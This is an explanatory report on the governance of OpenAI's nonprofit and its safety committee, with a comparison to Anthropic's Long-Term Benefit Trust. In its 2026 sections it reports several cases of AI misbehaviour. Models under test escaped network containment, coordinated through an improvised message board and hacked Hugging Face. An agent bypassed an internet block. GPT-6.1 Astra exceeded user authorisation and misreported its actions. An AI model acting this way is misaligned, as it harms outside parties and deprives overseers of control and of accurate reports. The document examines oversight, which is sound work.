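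In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to step in. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign, whose organisers include a former OpenAI employee, argued that ending nonprofit control would itself violate the charity's purpose. That purpose was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and building AGI was only a means to it. On this argument no price for control could be high enough, because the nonprofit would have money but no say over the technology it was founded to govern. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, urged both to reject even a $100 billion stake.

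On 5 May 2025 the board reversed course and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in the announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that the directors had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers accused the April petitioners of "factual misconceptions" for writing that OpenAI meant to eliminate nonprofit control. Their description was out of date by then, but it was a reasonable reading of the plan OpenAI had published in December.

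OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' returns. Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying that the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". If the 2024 investors had required the nonprofit to lose control, they must have dropped that demand. They seem to have cared more about uncapped shares, and perhaps thought that a friendly nonprofit board posed little threat.

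Not For Private Gain objected in a second letter that the new company's directors would still have no duty to put the mission ahead of investors and would instead balance the two, as in any public benefit corporation. The negotiations with the states over the next five months addressed part of that objection.

### What the 2025 agreements require

On 27 October 2025, Bonta's office signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection with much the same conditions, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

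**Control of the board.** The Foundation holds OpenAI's Class N shares, a special class of stock. As long as it does, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them. OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, weaken the Class N shares, or give other shares a vote in electing directors (with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions). OpenAI's investors have no override like the one at Larkfield, where investors could strip the guardian of its powers by a 75% vote.

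OpenAI Group's charter lets shareholders remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. If everyone voted, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take Microsoft plus about 84% of the shares held by staff and other investors. On a board of seven, shareholders could remove two directors a year, and the Foundation would choose their replacements. A hostile takeover of the board would therefore be very hard, though directors might still take a credible threat of removal into account. The Foundation's blocking power will shrink if OpenAI issues more shares and the Foundation doesn't buy any.

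The agreement leaves the Foundation's board free to give up the Class N shares. No clause covers who picks the Foundation's directors, and in practice the board has filled its own seats, as it did in 2023 and 2024. The Foundation's control therefore depends on its directors continuing to want the powers they have.

**Safety decisions must rest on the mission alone.** OpenAI Group's directors usually balance profit and public benefit, but the company's charter requires them to decide "safety and security issues" by the mission alone, without considering shareholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would cost $2 billion would break this rule, although the same vote could well fall within the safe harbour at an ordinary public benefit corporation.

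The agreement's effect depends heavily on what counts as a safety issue. Halting a release clearly counts, but the text doesn't settle whether lobbying against a safety law does, or moving computers from safety research to a new product. A board that wanted to consider financial interests could classify a decision as commercial. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has not publicly described how it decides which issues are safety issues.

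The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to OpenAI Group. It can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the two entities gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security actions, and the Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The scope of the right follows "current practice" and a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can block. Its chair, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter, later testified that the committee had formally delayed two releases.

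The committee's chair may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and must receive all the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything more they get about safety. The Foundation is also entitled to reasonable access, free of charge, to the company's models, research and employees, and the Foundation's board settles any dispute over what is reasonable. In 2022, OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT from social media. These clauses would make it much harder to excuse leaving directors uninformed in that way, although managers still prepare most of what a board reads.

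The chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may not serve on OpenAI Group's board, and at least one other Foundation director had to be off it within a year. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except the SSC chair sat on both boards, including Altman. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap does keep the people overseeing the company informed about what it is doing. But if the Foundation's directors used their power to dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, they would mostly be dismissing themselves.

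Not For Private Gain pointed out that if most of these directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Class N shares would chiefly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft. The directors would then be independent of investors but no more likely to refuse a profitable release. To address this, the agreement provides for annual training on the duties owed to each board, taught by OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second Foundation-only director.

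**Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent**, which means they come from outside its staff and management and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides whether a relationship or interest could do so. Unlike Nasdaq's test, the clause sets no fixed limits on payments, so it could be stricter than Nasdaq's or much looser. In 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website, and their fellow directors decide whether that compromises their independence.

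The Foundation must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission, or a charter amendment that would materially weaken the Class N shares. A voluntary surrender of those shares isn't on the list, though it would presumably count as a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The state has no veto, so to stop a change it would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within about three weeks. Members of a Foundation committee must also be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available four times a year. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent.

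### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit gave up its claim on profits above the investors' cap, which Transformer put at 100 times their original investment. In return it got its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this exchange was fair, because the company has not published the details of the caps or the size of the warrant. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should have received more than half of the company, because it was selling its claim on the enormous profits that would follow if AGI went well. His own article on the deal is titled *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The argument for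 the exchange is that the caps were so high that profits might never have exceeded them, leaving the nonprofit's claim worthless. A quarter of the company is already worth a lot, and would remain so even if OpenAI did only moderately well.

The Foundation's financial incentive matters more to the board's independence than whether the price is fair. A delay that took 1% off OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $1.3 billion on paper. The Foundation has plans for its money, having committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Directors are not allowed to consider that loss when they decide about safety, but they will know about it. Not For Private Gain raises the particular concern that the warrant rewards speed. That seems somewhat overstated because, by OpenAI's description, the warrant depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed release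 that badly damaged the company would hurt the Foundation too.

The nonprofit also stopped running the business directly. It had never held most of the economic interest (before the restructuring it had about 2% of the equity, according to one report, plus the profits above the cap). But it had full control of management, and it told investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. That priority now covers only safety and security. When OpenAI Group's directors decide on prices, acquisitions or political lobbying, they balance the mission against the shareholders' interests, and a court will rarely question the result. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, which left open the possibility of never selling it, but the restructuring ended that arrangement.

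Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". He also wrote that the board had made several changes because of its talks with the attorneys general, and that these changes had made OpenAI better. Not For Private Gain judged the outcome "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but much better than the December 2024 plan.

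These two verdicts conflict less than they appear to, because Taylor was comparing OpenAI with its rivals, and the critics were comparing it with its own past. The nonprofit kept a great deal compared with the December plan. It lost most of the authority it had outside safety in 2023, but on safety it gained written powers, rights to information and a state official to oversee them. The 2023 board had found out about products after their release, despite its broader authority.

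### Musk v. Altman

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a business on top of the charity. He asked the court to award $150 billion in damages, remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI told the court that he was suing to sabotage a rival.

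The trial ended on 18 May 2026. After less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed all the claims. The law allowed three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the cut-off dates for the three counts were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, and the jury found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. Musk said he would appeal to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. (An appeal that xAI brought there in 2026 concerns a separate dispute over trade secrets.)

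The verdict left the main legal questions open, because the jury did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. The case does show that time limits suit this kind of complaint badly, since a company usually moves away from its mission in small steps. In early 2021 OpenAI's for-profit arm was two years old and ChatGPT did not exist, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show harm. By the time the harm was obvious enough to be worth suing over, the deadline had passed in the jury's view.

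In April 2025, before the verdict, California denied Musk's request for relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. The attorneys general were not plaintiffs in his case and kept their own rights when he lost it. They remain the only people outside OpenAI with clear authority to enforce the charity's purpose, and they can also enforce the 2025 agreements. Jennings has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Horwitz was less confident before the settlement, warning that when the sums reach $150 billion "the law has a way of getting weak".

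### Whether the board or the states preserved nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit would have stayed in control if the directors had done nothing, but they published a plan to end its control. They abandoned the plan after Jennings had been reviewing it for seven months. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the reversal as following "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. The department has reason to claim credit, but Taylor and Altman gave much the same account.

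The board also had a selfish reason to reverse. If the nonprofit sold control, someone might have to pay for it, and Musk's bid suggested a price of around $100 billion. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the bid was irrelevant because control wasn't changing hands. In February 2025, before the reversal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board as a defence against a hostile takeover. Keeping control may have looked cheaper and safer than giving it away, whatever the attorneys general thought.

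That could explain what happened in May, but not the terms agreed in October. In May OpenAI's lawyers described the new company's directors as balancing three interests, with no exception for safety. By October there was a safety exception, the SSC was staying with the Foundation under a chair who sat only on that board, and the state had a right to advance notice. None of this was needed to fend off Musk. The attorneys general most likely asked for it. The board deserves some credit for agreeing to strong terms when it could have litigated, especially since its lawyers had reserved their arguments about how far California's authority reached. But on the public evidence, the states did more than the directors to preserve what remains of nonprofit control.

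The investors' terms gave the two states some of their bargaining power. SoftBank's extra $20 billion depended on OpenAI restructuring by about the end of 2025, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring past that date. The deadline that put pressure on the board to restructure therefore also gave OpenAI a reason to settle. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records SoftBank's final payment on 26 December, two months after the settlement.

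Now that the money has been paid, that leverage is gone, and the attorneys general have to rely on meetings, notices and the threat of going to court. They may regain some of it if OpenAI goes public, which Altman called "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). If new investors wanted the Class N shares weakened first, the Foundation's board would have to agree, and California would get its 21 days' notice.

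## OpenAI, 2026: the safety committee's powers in use

Since the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has had written power to halt a model's release. In the year that followed, the committee's chair testified that it had twice asked for delays. During the same year, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and OpenAI cancelled a major release shortly before launch. The committee seems to act on models it receives for review, but it is much less clear that it hears about dangers that arise earlier.

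### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could cause severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

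OpenAI's staff test each new model. The Safety Advisory Group, leaders from across the company, then recommends what safeguards the model needs, and management can accept or reject the recommendation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC oversees these decisions and can intervene.

Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has "final authority" over releases, but this is true only when it steps in. If the committee has only a veto, its members must notice a problem in time and object, or the model is released on management's approval. A consent requirement would prevent OpenAI from releasing any model until the members are satisfied. The "effective approval right" in the 2025 agreements sounds like a consent requirement,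 but only the unpublished contract would show which power the committee has.

The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring, so it does not settle the question either. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that the framework still did not mention the two separate companies or the committee's power to stop a release.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. But California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the newer one. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the newer framework leaves out two important commitments: to stop development at the Critical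 level until safeguards exist, and to cover models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Who sits on the committee and who works for it

When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June, and Kolter followed later that year. Altman has since left, and Kolter now chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, who researches how to keep AI under human control, joined in September 2026.

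All the committee's members serve part-time. Kolter, for example, was running Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department when he joined. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to supply staff and resources free of charge, but the contract for this is also unpublished.

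At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, calling it a "grantmaking organization", and said that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain cites this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. One answer about research staff is weak evidence for that, and a committee can question researchers without employing any.

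Still, Taylor was right about where the expertise is. The people who test OpenAI's models mostly work for OpenAI. A committee member who doubts a result can ask those same people, redo the work in their own spare time, or look for an outside test. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the committee can't count on an outsider having studied the model it is reviewing.

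### Two delays and no pushback

Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best evidence that the committee uses its power. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before a final review, which also caused delays. He said there had been no pushback.

The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. If managers know the committee will ask for a certain test, they have a reason to run it before they set a launch date, without anyone having to refuse a launch.

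It is hard to tell how much the formal delays cost, because neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said publicly which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what changed in the meantime. The committee has existed since 2024, so the delays could predate the 2025 agreements. The lack of pushback might mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the requests were small, such as a week's wait, and gave management little reason to object. Nothing on record suggests that the SSC has ever asked for a delay as costly as the one in the Larkfield example.

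Kolter was also testifying under oath in a case where evidence that the nonprofit had real power helped OpenAI. There is no particular reason to doubt him, but "sort of formally requested" is modest wording for a committee that can order a halt. Management agreed to the delay, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if it refused.

### What the committee heard about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had lowered their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

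OpenAI had several chances to catch this early. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first to late May, when an internal team noticed an agent (a model working on its own) using an improvised message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. The security team repaired it, and the tests resumed within days. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

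Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The committee first appears in the public record at that point. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new security controls, which were slowing research, and on their impact. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. On 28 July OpenAI said it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In its longer account of 26 August, OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings but did not mention the committee. It hasn't said whether any committee member knew of the warnings before 20 July.

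If the leaders dealing with the July crash didn't know what a team in their own company had seen in May, the part-time directors probably didn't either. The chair's right to see what OpenAI Group's directors see only helps if the warning reaches those directors. In 2022, managers knew things about ChatGPT that the board did not, but in 2026 the senior people seem not to have known about the warning either, so a right to see their papers doesn't solve the problem. The committee would need its own staff to read incident reports, or a rule that sends certain alarms straight to it.

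It might have made no difference. The team that saw the message board didn't grasp its significance, and a director who read a one-line report in June might have missed it too. Kolter, a specialist in making AI systems robust, would have been more likely than most to see it.

Better reporting would not solve a further problem. Every intervention Kolter described concerned a model on its way to release, and this prototype would never have come up for a release review. The 2025 agreements also give the committee oversight of how the company develops models, so it had the authority to examine internal testing, but nobody has shown that it was doing so.

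Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to decide safety questions by the mission alone. There is little evidence of a breach. The promise binds directors, and as far as anyone knows, no director took part in the decision to resume testing. Staff made that decision, and they may not have been thinking about shareholders. Because the promise concerns directors' motives, it can do little about decisions that directors never see.

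OpenAI afterwards paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI says it restarted that run on 28 August under stricter requirements. It presents the pauses and the restart as the company's decisions. The pauses were larger sacrifices than anything publicly credited to the committee.

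On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI should halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had announced new protections for Astra and promised to rewrite the framework, but the new standard was not yet in the framework when Not For Private Gain wrote its report shortly before the release. A company that writes its standard after building the model can simply describe the protections it already has, so a safety committee could reasonably have insisted on the written standard first.

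OpenAI caught its next known escape much sooner than in the summer, when it had taken weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was in that category, staff were slow to act. After stopping the run, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

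### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Jain objected to how the model behaved when it worked alone. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It was also less prone to "laziness", meaning it gave up less easily on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its instructions.

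Management most likely made the decision. Jain is an executive, the reports attribute the findings to OpenAI's own safety team, and neither Rai nor Mint mentions the SSC. That fits the normal procedure, in which Altman or a delegate decides and the committee need not act if the answer is no. The committee may have asked questions that led to the result, but there is no public evidence that it did.

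When management itself stops a flawed model, that is good for safety, because the company has less need of a safety committee. But it is weak evidence about the board's independence, because the board did not have to overrule management.

The refusal also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's business. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement, and a spokesperson said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Customers who give an AI access to their code or company accounts don't want it to exceed its instructions and misreport the result, so a purely commercial company might have held the model back as well. After a summer of security incidents, another incident could have hurt OpenAI more than the delay did. OpenAI released a later version,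 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

However, OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to tell customers that the next product wasn't coming. None of the faults Jain listed falls under the framework's three tracked capabilities, so management held the model to a standard that the framework's thresholds did not impose. The hard case for the committee would be a model that would sell well and satisfy customers but is dangerous mainly to other people, and OpenAI has not publicly refused to release such a model.

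### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

By late October 2026 the Foundation's board had 11 members, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The ties listed below are taken from Not For Private Gain's September report and from *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that graded the company a year after the restructuring.

| Foundation director | Also on OpenAI Group's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
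|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI; holds over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer; owns shares in the chip company Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
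| David Vélez | Yes | Runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, but may attend meetings | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, non-voting observer | None listed; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

The 2025 agreements require a majority of OpenAI Group's board to be independent, which now means five of its nine directors. Eight qualify if employment is the only tie that disqualifies a director, but only three would if every tie in the table did. The board has not said which directors it considers independent.

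Some of these ties are less worrying than others. OpenAI appointed Vélez and Vince on 21 July, the same day it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) quotes Taylor as saying that their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", and interprets the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. The banks they run buy from OpenAI, but a bank has as much reason to want a reliable product as an early one. The purchases are almost certainly too small to fail Nasdaq's 5% test, since even on OpenAI's 2024 revenue a bank would have to pay it more than $185 million a year to do so.

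Owning shares in a supplier creates a more direct conflict. About two months after the 2025 agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip supplier Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. Slowing down training for safety reasons would reduce OpenAI's need for chips, so a director with such shares could lose money even without owning any of OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* calls deals like this self-dealing. Whether this one was depends on whether the three men took part in approving the contract, which the campaigners do not establish. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation into Altman's holdings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into them before any listing.

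D'Angelo was one of the SSC's first members. If he, Nakasone and Seligman are all still on it, three of its five members also owe duties to OpenAI Group, and one of the three has money in a supplier.

Christiano's appointment on 9 September, by contrast, gave the Foundation its second director from outside OpenAI Group's board, about seven weeks before the deadline in the agreements. The OpenAI Foundation states that he only observes OpenAI Group's board, without a vote, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. He led OpenAI's alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

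OpenAI put an informed critic, Christiano, on the one committee that can halt a release. He has warned that AI could soon bring a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. *OpenAI Report Card* suspects that his appointment was a publicity move, given the uproar over safety at the time. OpenAI may have wanted the good publicity, but a board that only wanted to look careful could have chosen someone less outspoken.

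How much he can do there depends on his colleagues. He has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board, and the nine directors who sit on both boards control who fills its empty seats. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee would also need the support of those nine directors if it blocked a release and management resisted.

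### The campaigners' charges and the missing report

*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accuses the company of removing safety from its mission and of dissolving four safety teams in about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

The charge about the mission is the weaker of the two. OpenAI dropped a reference to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement, but Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, rates the company compliant on keeping its mission. The loss of safety teams matters more because the committee relies on the company's staff to find problems. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems also announced his departure in July, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

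Not For Private Gain reviews the agreements clause by clause. Its September report lists no confirmed breaches but marks three clauses as potentially breached: the mission-only rule for safety decisions, the supply of staff and resources to the nonprofit, and the independent majority. The group suspects a failure in each case but lacks the documents to prove it. State and federal officials can demand documents that campaigners can't. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over records about safety incidents.

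OpenAI gives a more favourable account. It says Christiano's appointment builds on the structure it agreed with the two states, and that the Foundation is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California's governor for stricter safety rules, including independent audits. It also published a long and often unflattering account of its models' behaviour, and let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own. But both groups studied the models' behaviour, and OpenAI has released no similar account of what its directors knew.

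The 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to state when the committee has delayed a model and why, how it learned of each safety incident, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, signed in February 2026. The answer about the Pentagon contract would help show what OpenAI counts as a safety decision. The other answers would mostly be dates and model names, which OpenAI could publish without revealing much to a competitor.

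## Anthropic, 2023–2026: a trust with no stake in profits chooses directors

Anthropic's seven co-founders all worked at OpenAI before starting the company in 2021. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic began as a business, a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2023 it gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose some of its directors and eventually most of them.

### How the Trust works

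The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares, called Class T, which carry votes in board elections and almost no claim on profits. Anthropic created them when it closed a funding round in 2023. It planned for the Trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust can also remove the directors it elects. Investors in that round and later rounds got the right to elect one director of their own.

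Five trustees run the Trust, and none may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, according to Morley and colleagues, but they make the final choice.

The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's, so the trustees must ensure that the company balances shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and its mission of developing AI responsibly. A trustee who cared only about safety would arguably be breaking the rules. The 2023 design did not require Anthropic's directors or trustees to decide safety questions by the mission alone, as OpenAI's directors must now do.

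In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue if the trustees depart from its terms. A purpose trust needs someone else to do this. At Anthropic, the company can sue, and so can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Nobody can sue on behalf of the public, whereas the attorneys general can for OpenAI's nonprofit.

The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trustees before certain major steps. Under the charter in force in 2024, the trustees had five days to intervene before a transfer of shares carrying half the votes or more, much less than the 21 days California gets at OpenAI.

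### Why the trustees choose directors and don't run the company

Anthropic's case for the Trust starts from externalities, the costs and benefits of a deal for people who took no part in it. Customers, staff and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public can't, and Anthropic expected AI's effects on the public to be unusually large. A PBC's directors may consider those effects, but they answer only to shareholders, so nothing pushes them to. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which has votes but no financial interest in the share price.

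Anthropic argued that the trustees could be limited to electing directors because its mission and its commercial success seldom conflict from day to day, since safety research requires advanced models and advanced models require revenue. It expected the Trust to matter in rare, extreme cases, such as deciding whether to test a dangerous model properly or get it to market first. Anthropic also called the Trust an experiment and phased in its powers so that the company could correct mistakes before the stakes were highest.

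Two weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, spent that Thanksgiving assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, thought the same thing could happen there.

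Hadfield was probably closer to the truth. The trustees can't dismiss a chief executive, but directors can, and a majority of directors chosen by the Trust could have fired Dario Amodei as four OpenAI directors fired Altman. Anthropic's design still makes a sudden dismissal less likely, because its directors have some duty to investors and a worried trustee has to persuade a director before anything happens. That extra step would also slow down a justified refusal, because trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them before the launch date.

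### Late appointments

The trustees were slow to use their powers. The table shows when they could first fill each seat and when they did.

| Seat | Trust could fill it from | Director | Appointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Autumn 2023 (planned) | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent | May 2024 |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft and Trump White House official | February 2026 |
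| Fourth | When the board grew beyond five | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 |

The November 2024 date comes from a clause in Anthropic's charter, quoted in a reader's comment on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The clause gave the Trust its third seat on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money years before the 2027 date.

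Three directors would have been a majority of the planned five, but the board kept three members whom the Trust had not chosen: Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The Trust therefore needed a fourth director for a majority. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up a majority of the board.

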